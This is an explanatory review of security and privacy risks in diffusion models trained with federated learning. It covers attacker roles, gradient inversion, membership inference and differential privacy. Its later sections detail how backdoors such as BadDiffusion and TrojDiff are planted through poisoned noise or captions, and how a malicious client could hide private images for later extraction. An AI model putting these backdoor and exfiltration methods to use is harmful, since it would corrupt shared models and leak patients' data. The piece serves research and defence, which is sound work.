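# Security and privacy risks of diffusion models trained with federated learning

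## How diffusion models are trained across clients and who can attack them

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Federated learning lets several data holders, called clients, train one model together while each keeps its own data. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the clients' results into a shared global model and sends it back to them. In the standard example, the clients are hospitals. A single hospital rarely has enough brain scans to train a good diffusion model, and consent and data-protection rules make it hard to copy every hospital's scans to one place.

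Federated learning keeps raw data on each client, but this doesn't guarantee privacy, because each client computes what it sends from that data, and what it sends can reveal information about it. Federated learning also lets every client, including a malicious one, influence a model that all the others will use. Researchers have long studied both problems in classifiers (models that map an input to a label). Experiments on federated diffusion models are much rarer, and much of the concern about them is based on results from classifiers or from diffusion models that one party trained on pooled data. Whether those results apply to federated diffusion models depends on fairly fine details of what a client computes and who can see it.

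### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with mobile devices in mind, whose data are often too private or too bulky to send to a data centre. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, is still the most widely used way to combine client models, according to a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. One round goes like this:

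1. The server sends the current global model, a long vector of parameters θ_r, to all clients or to a random subset of them.
2. Each client k trains that model on its own dataset D_k for one or more passes (local epochs) and arrives at its own parameters θ_k.
3. Each client sends θ_k to the server.
4. The server takes the weighted mean, in which a client with more records counts for more:

θ_{r+1} = Σ_k w_k · θ_k, with w_k = |D_k| / |D|

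Here |D| is the total number of records that the participating clients hold. Because the weights sum to one, we can also write the rule as θ_{r+1} = θ_r + Σ_k w_k · Δ_k, where Δ_k = θ_k − θ_r is client k's update. The rule scales each client's update down by the factor w_k, but the rule itself does not prevent a client from enlarging its update beforehand to compensate.

The size of w_k depends on the kind of federation. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) distinguishes cross-device learning, with up to millions of phones or sensors, from cross-silo learning among a few organisations with powerful computers. Diffusion models take a lot of computation to train, and the experiments with them mostly resemble the cross-silo case. In *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (Shaji, Kurian and colleagues,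 2026), a brain-scan study, five sites took part in every round. Their scan counts imply weights between roughly 14 and 24 per cent, so a single malicious site would have far more influence on the model than one phone among a million.

### What a diffusion model learns

Training a diffusion model begins by ruining images on purpose. Take a training image x_0, pick a timestep t between 1 and T (usually T = 1,000), draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

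x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t, where the β_s are a fixed schedule of small noise variances. In the common schedule, β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, x_1 is almost the clean image, and image and noise have about equal weight near t = 260. By t = 1,000 the coefficient on the image is about 0.006, so x_T is practically pure noise.

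The network, written ε_θ, receives x_t and t and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over images, timesteps and noise draws:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

This is ordinary regression, and the trainer knows the target because it has just generated the noise. The network can't recover the exact noise from one noisy picture because many combinations of image and noise would give the same x_t. At the optimum, it predicts the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t, which gives the best direction in which to denoise (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) derived this loss by dropping the weights from a more complicated likelihood bound, which puts less emphasis on small t, where there is little noise to remove, and more on the harder steps.

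To generate an image, one draws x_T from pure Gaussian noise and walks backwards from t = T to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1−β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Here z is fresh noise (zero at the last step) and the schedule fixes σ_t. Each step subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, scales the result up very slightly and adds the fresh noise. Many models also take a condition such as a text prompt or a diagnosis. Latent diffusion models run this process on a compressed version of the image and need a separate autoencoder to compress and decompress images.

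Unlike a classifier, which labels an image, a diffusion model generates an image from noise. An attacker can therefore place a hidden trigger in the starting noise, and the generated images can reveal training data that the model has retained.

### What happens when clients train one together

The two procedures are straightforward to combine. *Training Diffusion Models with Federated Learning* (de Goede, Cox and Decouchant, 2024) describes FedDiffuse, which is FedAvg with the noise-prediction loss as the local objective. The client draws a separate t and ε for each image in a batch, forms x_t, computes the loss and takes a gradient step. After several local epochs, it uploads its parameters.

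Either the client or the server can draw t and ε, a choice that doesn't arise in classifier training. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, point out that the server could draw both and send them with the model, and that either arrangement is equivalent to central training as an optimisation problem. The two arrangements differ a lot in privacy, because a server trying to work out x_0 from a client's gradient faces three unknowns if the client keeps t and ε to itself, but only one if the server chose them.

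Systems also differ in what clients upload. Huang and colleagues study clients that send the gradient of a single batch. FedAvg clients send parameters after many steps. In the brain-scan study, each site made one pass over its data per round, or between 50 and 90 gradient steps per upload at the stated batch sizes. Combining so many steps should make it harder to pick out any one image. But the server received an upload from every site in each of 2,000 rounds for the diffusion network alone. In an earlier stage, the sites had trained the autoencoder together and also shared its optimiser's running averages. Two variants of FedDiffuse send less. One splits the network's parts among the clients each round, which cuts traffic by 25 per cent. In the other, clients upload only the decoder half of the network, which cuts it by 74 per cent. De Goede and colleagues designed these variants to save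 bandwidth, which doesn't necessarily mean they leak less.

The final release is usually the weights of the global model, which every client already has, but it can instead consist only of generated images. *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (2026) sorts the field by whether participants exchange model updates, synthetic samples or denoising predictions, and cites a project that pools synthetic brain scans from separately trained site models. *Diffusion Federated Dataset* (Hahn and Lee, 2025) also produces a synthetic dataset, by sampling jointly from local models, on the grounds that parameter averaging often fails to train diffusion models stably when client data differ.

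### How good the images are, and what uneven data costs

Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. On small greyscale images of clothing, de Goede and colleagues got an FID of 43 with central training, 39 with five federated clients and 61 with ten. However, the federated clients made five passes over the data per round, while the central baseline made one. When clients made only one pass, quality fell below what the researchers considered acceptable as they added clients. These results suggest that federated training is comparable to central training for a few clients if it is given more computation.

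Vora, Bouacida and colleagues (2024), in *FedDM*, tested harder images, with ten clients of whom six contributed per round. Central training reached an FID of 5.38 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), against 6.16 with federation. For celebrity faces the pair was 6.73 and 6.94, and for larger photographs of churches, with a latent diffusion model, 9.07 and 12.49. The gap is small until the resolution goes up. (The CIFAR-10 figure deserves some caution, since the paper also reports 7.24 for what appear to be the same settings.)

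Training is harder when the clients' datasets differ in distribution (non-IID data), as they tend to in practice. For example, one hospital may see mostly elderly patients while another uses a different scanner. Each client then pulls the model towards its own data, and the averaged model may fit none of them well. With five clients and moderately skewed labels, the full version of FedDiffuse still did well, with an FID of 43 instead of 39, but the variant that splits the network among clients went from 41 to 61. *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much harder setting, with 100 clients that each held only a few classes of CIFAR-10 and 15 per cent of them taking part in each round. Plain FedAvg reached an FID of 39.3, while the paper's own method, FedDDPM, reached 22.3.

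Before federated training starts in FedDDPM, every client trains a diffusion model on its own data alone, for 400 epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and uploads it to the server. The server samples synthetic images from each local model and uses the images to correct the global model after every round. Peng and colleagues assume the server is trusted. A server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients' data would have a separate generator for each client's private data, fitted to a few hundred images. That is considerably more information than it would get from FedAvg.

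None of these systems was in real use. De Goede and colleagues ran all their clients on one graphics card, Vora and colleagues used one workstation, and Peng and colleagues also report simulations. The brain-scan study by Shaji and colleagues comes closest to practice. They trained on a research testbed, using retrospective, de-identified scans from two large Alzheimer's collections, which they divided into five simulated sites by study phase and scanner maker. Federated training matched central training in how reliably the generated scans showed the intended diagnosis, and it produced more realistic but less varied scans. These results are good evidence that the method can work on medical data, but little evidence of how well a federation of actual hospitals, with staff turnover and rushed software updates, would withstand an attack.

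Privacy testing has also lagged behind. Shaji and colleagues call privacy the deciding factor in favour of federation because scans never leave their site. Keeping scans on site doesn't by itself guarantee privacy, and they ran no attack to test it. Vora and colleagues left the privacy analysis to future work.

### Four attackers

Whether federated training is secure depends on who the attacker is. The participants see and control different things, so an attack that is easy for one can be impossible for another.

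| Attacker | What it sees | What it controls | Attacks open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own data and every global model it receives | Its data, its training procedure and the update it uploads | Planting backdoors; hiding its site's images in the global model for later retrieval |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update in every round, the global model, sometimes t and ε | Only its normal duties | Gradient inversion; membership inference against one client; everything an outsider can do |
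| Another client, honest but curious | The global models of successive rounds and its own updates | Only its honest contribution | Membership inference; extraction of memorised images; reconstruction from changes in the global model |
| Outsider with the released model | The final weights, or only generated images | Prompts and, with the weights, the starting noise | Membership inference; extraction of memorised images; setting off a backdoor that someone else planted |

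A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples almost exactly. Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from what a client sends.

The malicious client has the most freedom to act. *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, 2024), one of the few studies to attack a federated diffusion model directly, gives this attacker full control over local training and the upload, plus knowledge of the number of clients. In its unusual scenario, the attacker works inside an organisation that has blocked USB drives and outside network access, which prevents them from copying the private images directly. Instead, they train the diffusion model to produce the images in response to secret triggers.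 Once the trusted server releases the global model, the same person acts as an outsider and uses the triggers to collect the images. The attack would fail if the federation released only samples generated from ordinary noise, because the attacker could not input a trigger.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies everything that passes through it. Huang and colleagues add that such a server holds the trained diffusion model, which it can use as a guide to what plausible images look like. A server that cheats, for instance by sending out doctored models, would be stronger still. The standard countermeasure to a curious server is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) noted in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a server that cannot see individual updates cannot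 inspect them for sabotage. Secure aggregation therefore helps malicious clients. It also doesn't fit FedDDPM's opening stage, because the server there needs each client's model separately.

A client can also attack other clients. It doesn't receive their individual updates, but it can subtract one global model from the next and remove its own weighted contribution to get the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. If there are only two clients, this sum is exactly the other client's update, up to scale, but with a hundred clients the individual updates are hard to separate. Wilson's thesis, *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, showed that a curious client can reconstruct other clients' images. That finding concerns federated learning in general and is not a measurement on diffusion models.

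*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the model. Black-box attackers see only finished images, grey-box attackers can also see the intermediate denoising outputs, and white-box attackers have the parameters and the code. A federation can keep outsiders at the black-box level by releasing only images, but it cannot restrict its own clients this way because they need the parameters to train.

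### How to measure an attack

FID compares two sets of images by their statistics. A pretrained network turns every image into a feature vector, and one computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the vectors for the real (r) and generated (g) sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

FID scores from different papers aren't comparable. On the same clothing dataset, the central baseline of de Goede and colleagues scored 43 and that of Vora and colleagues scored 5.07, but the two were trained for different amounts of time, and one score was computed from 5,000 generated images and the other from 50,000. FID also doesn't detect copying. Peng and colleagues compute it against the training set, which they say is standard, so a model that only reproduced its training images would get a near-perfect score. Researchers studying attacks mainly use FID to check whether a backdoor or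 a defence has damaged the model's normal output.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between two images, averaged over all pixels. An MSE of zero means the images are identical. It measures how closely a triggered model reproduces the attacker's target, or how closely an image reconstructed from a gradient matches the original. The value depends on the pixel scale, so the same pair of images has four times the MSE when pixels run from −1 to 1 as when they run from 0 to 1.

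Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a backdoor produces the result the attacker wanted. For a classifier, this is the share of triggered inputs that get the wrong label the attacker chose. A diffusion model outputs an image, so evaluators have to set a threshold for how closely it must match the target, and the success rate depends on that threshold.

Membership inference needs different metrics. The attack scores each record and labels those above a cutoff as members. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of members correctly labelled against the share of non-members wrongly labelled, across all cutoffs. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC is an average, it can hide harm to a small group. If an attack identifies 5 per cent of members with certainty and can only guess about the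 rest, its AUC is only 0.525, even though it reveals that those people's records were in the training data. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (TPR at low FPR) makes this harm visible. It is the share of members the attack finds while wrongly labelling, say, one non-member in a thousand. In this example it would be about 5 per cent, some fifty times what guessing achieves.

### What differential privacy promises

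All of these measures describe attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee about attacks in general. In the standard definition, which Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro set out, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

(This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the noise ε in the diffusion equations.) For training, the output is either the finished model or everything the server publishes along the way. With ε = 1, the difference between d and d′ can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus a small allowance δ, which should be less than one over the number of records. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee alone rules out very little.

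What DP protects depends on how "neighbouring" datasets are defined. If they differ in one record, DP hides whether that record was in the data. If they differ in all the data of one client, DP hides whether the client took part, which is a much stronger guarantee. Record-level DP gives weaker protection to a person who has several records. In the brain-scan study, the first site held 1,548 training scans from 436 people, an average of between three and four each. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one scan weakens to 4ε for a person with four scans. If ε = 2 for each scan, that person's guarantee is ε = 8, and the factor by which their data can change the probability of any output rises from about 7 to about 3,000. A hospital that promises its patients "differential privacy" should say whether the guarantee applies to each scan or each patient.

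Either the clients or the server can add the noise that the guarantee requires. In local DP, each client perturbs its contribution before sending it, which protects against the server as well. In central DP, the server perturbs the combined update, which gives client-level protection against everyone who sees only the result, but not against the server. Hiding a whole client is also far easier when there are many clients. With five hospitals, one may account for nearly a quarter of the average, so the noise has to cover a very large contribution.

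## Three views of the danger

Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to train a diffusion model across clients. Some argue that diffusion models make federated learning more vulnerable than classifiers do. Others suggest that federated conditions keep the risks small. A third group argues that federation alone guarantees nothing, so anyone who promises privacy has to prove it.

### The case that diffusion models make things worse

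Gradient inversion has been one of the main privacy worries for federated classifiers. Gan and colleagues describe that leak as fairly modest, because the attacker recovers a small amount of data and can't choose which. They argue that a diffusion model lets an attacker choose thousands of images in advance and recover them in high quality.

A diffusion model is better suited than a classifier to smuggling out pictures because it outputs whole pictures. A classifier with ten classes returns only ten numbers per image, while a diffusion model returns 3,072 even for a 32-by-32 colour image. A diffusion model is also trained to restore pictures from noise, so reproducing one particular scan is close to what it normally learns to do. When the federation releases the model, it also releases the images hidden in it. In this scenario, the participants chose a diffusion model partly because its images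 are supposed to differ from the originals, so they have little reason to look for copies.

The insider steals from their own site, so the attack doesn't let one hospital read another hospital's scans.

The server is a threat to every client. In *GIDM*, the published version of their gradient-inversion paper, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe how such attacks work. The server makes up a dummy image, computes its gradient, and adjusts the image until the gradient matches the one the client sent. They note that this search gets exponentially harder as images grow, so the attacker needs a way to rule out implausible images. Some attacks on classifiers use a generative model from elsewhere for this. In a diffusion federation, the server already has one, trained on the clients' own data. It can save a client's gradient and attack it with the finished model once training ends. If the argument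 is right, improving the global model also makes the attack more effective.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Arguments that federated diffusion models are fairly safe come from papers with various aims, not from a group united around that view. Some of the researchers who make these arguments have also designed attacks. Jiaxu Miao, for example, co-wrote both *DataStealing* and a paper on how averaging models reduces memorisation.

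In *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), Liu, Guan and colleagues split one dataset into equal shards, trained a separate diffusion model on each, averaged the weights, and started again from the average. This is essentially FedAvg on one machine. They borrowed repeated averaging from federated learning because models that train separately for too long drift apart and merge badly. In their account, a diffusion model memorises images when training optimises it too far on them. If only one of ten models trains on a given image, averaging shrinks whatever that model alone learned about the image to roughly a tenth, while anything that all ten learned survives. A follow-up, *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), similarly suggests that a model may memorise less if it learns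 from other models' parameters instead of directly from the data. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) applies the idea to merging models that were trained separately from start to finish.

The argument has two gaps. First, where the data had classes, Liu and colleagues gave every shard the same number of images from each, but real clients are rarely so alike. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the model can learn about the disease only from that hospital's scans, and diluting their influence also dilutes what the model learns about it. Second, averaging doesn't protect updates from anyone who has access to them before they are averaged, such as a server that receives each one separately.

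Model size is another reason for optimism. Mendieta, Sun and Chen (2024), in *Navigating Heterogeneity and Privacy in One-Shot Federated Learning with Diffusion Models*, had each client train a diffusion model and send it to the server once. Their models had about 5.8 million parameters, and they expect federated models to be small in general, and so less likely to memorise than the large models in which other researchers had found copies of training images. But at one parameter per pixel value, 5.8 million parameters would hold about 1,900 small colour photographs. This crude count suggests that such a model could copy quite a few images, though not a whole dataset. Mendieta and colleagues also concede that for an attacker who holds a client's diffusion model, generating images from it is a more logical option than inverting gradients. This supports Gan and colleagues' side of the argument.

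Huang and colleagues give a reason why inversion should be harder with diffusion models than with classifiers. An attacker inverting a classifier has to find the image and its label. When the clients training a diffusion model draw the timestep and the noise themselves, the attacker has to find both as well as the image, and the noise alone has as many values as the image (49,152 for a 128-by-128 colour picture). Huang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for classifiers don't transfer easily, but they went on to design an attack that estimates the image, timestep and noise together.

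### Attacks under realistic conditions

The last argument for limited risk is that published attacks often assume conditions that favour the attacker. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this case in most detail in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, objecting to studies in which malicious clients make up 20 to 50 per cent of the total or take part in every round. Suppose there are 100 clients and the server picks ten at random each round. To be 99 per cent certain of having at least four malicious clients in a round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100. The chance that the server picks a given client in five particular rounds in a row is one in 100,000.

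Chen and colleagues then tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, using 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. In their realistic setting, between 1 and 10 per cent of clients were malicious, client data were uneven, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. Attackers could not enlarge their updates. They averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it fluctuated, rather than reporting only the final round's rate.

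Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere in the idealised setting, but in the realistic one the results depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective and three others did much worse. On Purchase100, also tabular, one attack reached a high success rate at a single configuration, where the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, though less uniform than the literature implies.

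This is good evidence against taking attack papers at face value, but weaker evidence that federated diffusion models are safe. All the tasks were classification, and the study left privacy attacks for later work. It also modelled federations of many consumer devices. When five sites all take part in every round, as in the brain-scan study, a malicious site can attack in every round, and the calculations about random selection no longer apply. The ban on enlarged updates also weakens the evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues justify it on the grounds that enlargement damages normal accuracy, but Gan and colleagues designed their attack to avoid such problems by enlarging only selected parameters, by a factor that it keeps adjusting.

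Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, and their table lists a defence against malicious updates for only three. Although attackers may be weaker in practice than in the literature, the defences are weaker too.

### The case for proof

de Goede and colleagues present federated training as a way to build a diffusion model together "without exposing local data". That is true of the raw files. Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, reply that sharing only gradients "does not inherently guarantee privacy", and they name the systems of de Goede and colleagues and of Vora and colleagues as examples. Diffusion models tend to memorise training data, they argue, and nobody had yet applied differential privacy to them effectively.

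Another concern is that anyone who holds a global model trained on all clients' data can generate images that don't copy any training image but still reflect patterns specific to one client. A hospital could, for example, learn something about a competitor's patients this way.

A proof's main attraction is that it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. In a July 2026 lecture with the same title as the paper, Patel (2026) explained that the guarantee of differential privacy survives any further processing, so anything later computed from a private model, without going back to the data, is just as private. Patel also said that a model trained jointly in the usual way has no guarantee, and that attackers can make it reveal sensitive information. The 2026 conference version of the paper sets a demanding standard by requiring that the shared model alone be unable to reproduce any client's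 data. To meet it, each client keeps part of the generating process to itself.

A privacy proof also has limits. Patel points out that differential privacy doesn't hide facts about a population. If a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, the finding may still harm smokers, but no single smoker's participation caused that harm. For the same reason, a guarantee for each scan wouldn't stop a competitor from learning what a hospital's patients are like in general. The guarantee also holds only for clients that follow the procedure. If every client adds its own noise before uploading, an insider who wants to leak images can leave the noise out.

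Patel and colleagues could accept everything Liu and colleagues believe about averaging and still ask for a proof, because they disagree with the optimists about what should count as protection. Gan and colleagues disagree with the optimists about how models behave, a question that experiments can settle.

### What would settle it

If a single client can plant a backdoor that survives averaging and gets past the server's filters without visibly damaging the global model, Gan and colleagues are right to worry. If the attack needs constant participation or ruins ordinary images, the optimists have the better case. *DOPA* (2025), on backdoors in federated learning, describes an attack designed for a single client that participates only occasionally. The attacker simulates the different ways other clients might train and looks for an update that works with all of them, so that uneven data help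 the attack instead of hindering it. Survival alone wouldn't show that diffusion models are more dangerous than classifiers, which can also have backdoors. The difference would have to come from the backdoor's output, since a diffusion model might reveal a private image where a classifier would give a wrong label.

The view that diffusion models make federation more dangerous would gain support if a diffusion model clearly revealed more about which records it was trained on than a classifier trained on the same records. If the two leak about equally, diffusion adds no new risk here, though Patel and colleagues would still want a bound on the leak.

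The strongest support for the optimistic view would be evidence that averaging reduces copying even when clients hold very different data. *PDFed* (2024) reports less memorisation with more participants, but also that models take longer to reach the same quality when more participants each hold less data. A model that copies less may simply have learned less so far, so the comparison has to be between models that generate equally good images.

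The pessimistic view is that the server can invert clients' updates, rebuilding recognisable images from what they actually send. These updates usually result from many training steps on many images, with noise that the server never sees. If inversion works only on the gradient of a single image, or only when the server chose the noise, then clients can mostly avoid the problem by changing how they train.

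The remaining question is whether clients can have a formal privacy guarantee and still get good images. *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* identifies the main obstacle as privacy noise, which does more damage as the image representation gets larger. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so adding the same amount of noise to each value makes the overall noise about four times as large. In the lecture, Patel quoted an earlier team whose private training on CIFAR-10 kept diverging even at ε of around 50, a privacy budget so loose that the guarantee is almost meaningless. If researchers can get good images at a small ε, the argument for proof holds in practice, and for privacy at least it matters much less who is right about averaging. Otherwise, hospitals that want a shared model will have to rely on the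 evidence from attacks, which is where the other two views disagree most.

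## How backdoors work in diffusion models and in classifiers

An attacker can usually plant a backdoor in a classifier by tampering only with the training data. In the standard method, BadNets, the attacker pastes a small pattern onto some training images and changes their labels to one chosen class. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), for example, malicious clients put a 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and relabelled those images as class 5.

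A classifier in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label, separated by decision boundaries. Training on the poisoned images makes the square such strong evidence for class 5 that adding it to almost any image moves that image into the class 5 region. Images without the square stay in their original regions, so accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes. The attacker has to teach the model very little, because the label already exists and picking one label out of ten takes less than four bits of information.

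A diffusion model that generates images from pure noise has no labels for an attacker to change. Its input is noise that the computer draws at generation time, so putting a trigger there requires changing the training procedure, not just the dataset. Each client in federated learning runs its own training, so a malicious client can make this change unless the federation controls the software on the client's machine.

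### A second path through the noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced a backdoor attack called BadDiffusion, and *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) introduced another at about the same time. Both attacks train the model on clean images as usual, but also train it to start from noise that carries the trigger and denoise it into something the attacker has chosen.

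In TrojDiff, the trigger δ is itself an image, with pixel values between −1 and 1. The main example is a picture of Hello Kitty. The attacker blends it into the noise in the proportion 1−γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.6, the value in most of the experiments, the starting noise is 40 per cent Hello Kitty and 60 per cent random static. For the poisoned examples, the noising equation becomes

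x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · γ · ε + √(1−ᾱ_t) · μ, with μ = (1−γ) · δ

Here x_0 is the attacker's target image, and the first term fades it out at the normal rate. The middle term is the usual Gaussian noise ε, shrunk by the factor γ. The last term is new and fades the trigger in as the target fades out. By the final timestep, the target has almost vanished and x_T is approximately μ + γε, the same kind of noise the attacker later feeds to the model. Setting γ = 1 removes the trigger and restores the ordinary equation.

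The network still has to predict ε, which is unusually easy when the target is a single image. In ordinary training the network can only predict an average, but here x_0 and μ never change, so x_t and t determine ε exactly. The network only has to detect the trigger and compute what remains after subtracting two fixed images.

The trigger is also easy to notice, at least in principle. In a 32-by-32 colour image, the mean squared value of clean noise is almost always between 0.9 and 1.1. With γ = 0.6, noise containing the trigger has a mean squared value of at most about 0.52. Clean noise practically never has a value that low, so the model can learn a separate behaviour for each kind of noise without much conflict.

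Chen, Song and Li fine-tuned pretrained models for 100,000 steps and tried three kinds of target. On CIFAR-10, when the target was the class "horse", a separate classifier recognised 90.1 per cent of the triggered images as horses, about the same share as for real test images of horses. When the target was handwritten eights, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, the figure was 99.3 per cent. When the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, the triggered images were nearly perfect copies, with an MSE of 0.00001. The FID of the ordinary output was on average no more than 0.20 higher than after clean fine-tuning.

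The attack needed enough training steps and some noise in the trigger. In a test on a faster version of the model, it failed completely after 20,000 steps but reached a success rate of 85.9 per cent by 50,000. With a noise-free white patch as the trigger, the MSE for the single picture rose about 160-fold, but a patch with just 10 per cent noise worked well.

BadDiffusion puts the trigger in the same place as TrojDiff but doesn't need a modified sampler. It leaves the Gaussian noise at full strength and stamps the trigger, such as a pair of glasses, onto a clean image that fades in as the target fades out. For these examples, the network learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of the stamped image. The weights therefore contain the correction that steers the model to the target, so the attacker can use the standard sampling code with different starting noise. A TrojDiff model predicts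 only the noise, so the attacker's modified sampler has to subtract the trigger at each step.

*PureDiffusion* (2024) describes these attacks in a common form, in which each noising step adds the trigger scaled by m(t) and noise with variance n(t). In ordinary diffusion, m(t) = 0 and n(t) = β_t. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that TrojDiff needs a separate schedule for the trigger, while BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

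On CIFAR-10, poisoning only 5 per cent of the training images was enough for BadDiffusion to work with most combinations of trigger and target. Chou and colleagues usually fine-tuned for 50 epochs, but ten were sometimes enough, which is about 3,900 gradient steps at their batch size. For 256-by-256 photographs of faces, with glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, poisoning 20 per cent was enough. The researchers also found by accident that clipping the model's estimate of the clean image to the valid pixel range at every step disabled the backdoor without harming ordinary images.

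### Captions as triggers, and a benchmark

A follow-up paper, *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), extended the attack to many more models and samplers and found the clipping defence less effective there. It also explained why BadDiffusion fails with some popular fast samplers. These samplers remove noise without adding fresh noise, which changes how large the trigger correction has to be. VillanDiffusion adjusts the correction during training to suit the type of sampler the victim is likely to use.

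VillanDiffusion can also backdoor text-to-image models. The attacker trains the model to produce the target image whenever the caption contains certain words, without having to change the separate network that encodes the caption. This attack is close to traditional data poisoning, although Chou and colleagues say that such poisoning doesn't work on diffusion models. The attack's loss is the ordinary denoising loss on the target image paired with the trigger caption, so a client could in principle plant the backdoor by adding mislabelled image-caption pairs to its dataset.

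It is less clear how well that would work. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the first broad benchmark for diffusion backdoors, compared nine attacks and four defences. A BadNets-style attack that poisoned only a small part of the dataset succeeded 34 per cent of the time and badly damaged the model's normal images. The caption version of VillanDiffusion reproduced its target almost perfectly, but it poisoned every training example and took 29 hours of computing.

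For attacks on unconditional models, which take no caption, Lin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a picture of a cat as the target and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent:

| Attack | MSE to the target | FID of normal images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 18.2 | 67 minutes |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 13.5 | 67 minutes |
| InviBackdoor (invisible trigger) | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |

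TrojDiff's MSE is thousands of times higher here than in the original paper. The target and training set-up were different, but a gap this large casts doubt on how near-perfect the copies would be under other conditions. An average MSE of 0.07 could mean that every copy is poor, or that most are excellent and some fail completely. In the second case, an attacker who needs only one good copy could still succeed.

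Classifier backdoors have one type of target, a wrong label, whereas Lin and colleagues distinguish five for diffusion models: producing a fixed image, adding a patch, adding an object, replacing an object and changing the style. Success is therefore harder to measure. When the goal was to turn dogs into cats, one attack did so in 95 per cent of images but kept only 5.5 per cent of the other details in the prompt. Another, EvilEdit, kept 85 per cent of the details, and its success rate was 37 per cent when measured with an image classifier but 61 per cent when GPT-4o answered questions about each picture. EvilEdit took 17 seconds and needed no training data, so a client wouldn't need much computing power to prepare such a backdoor.

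### What the attacker gains, and who can set it off

In these experiments, the backdoor gives the attacker control over somebody else's output, but it doesn't steal anything because the attacker already has the target picture. The attacker could make a product generate an offensive image, or corrupt a synthetic dataset that other people use for training. Chou and colleagues also mention a benign use, in which a company plants a trigger as a watermark to identify its own model. The backdoor becomes a means of theft when the target is something the attacker can see but can't export, as with the private images in the *DataStealing* scenario.

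A classifier outputs too little information per query to be much use for that kind of theft. If each query returns one of ten labels, extracting a single uncompressed 32-by-32 colour image would take about 7,400 queries.

A classifier backdoor, however, is easier for outsiders to trigger, because the trigger arrives with the input. An outsider can put a sticker in front of a camera or a mark on a scan without any access to the model. To trigger BadDiffusion in an image generator, an attacker has to replace the starting noise, which requires the weights or a service that accepts noise from its users. Releasing only samples therefore prevents outsiders from triggering the backdoor, as it would in the *DataStealing* scenario.

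There are two exceptions. A caption trigger works through any service that accepts prompts from the public, even if the weights are private. Chou and colleagues showed that BadDiffusion also works when a diffusion model is used to repair damaged pictures, where the user supplies the picture and the trigger can be part of it.

A malicious client has the model weights, so it can always trigger its own backdoor. However, an insider working on an isolated computer still has no way to get the result out.

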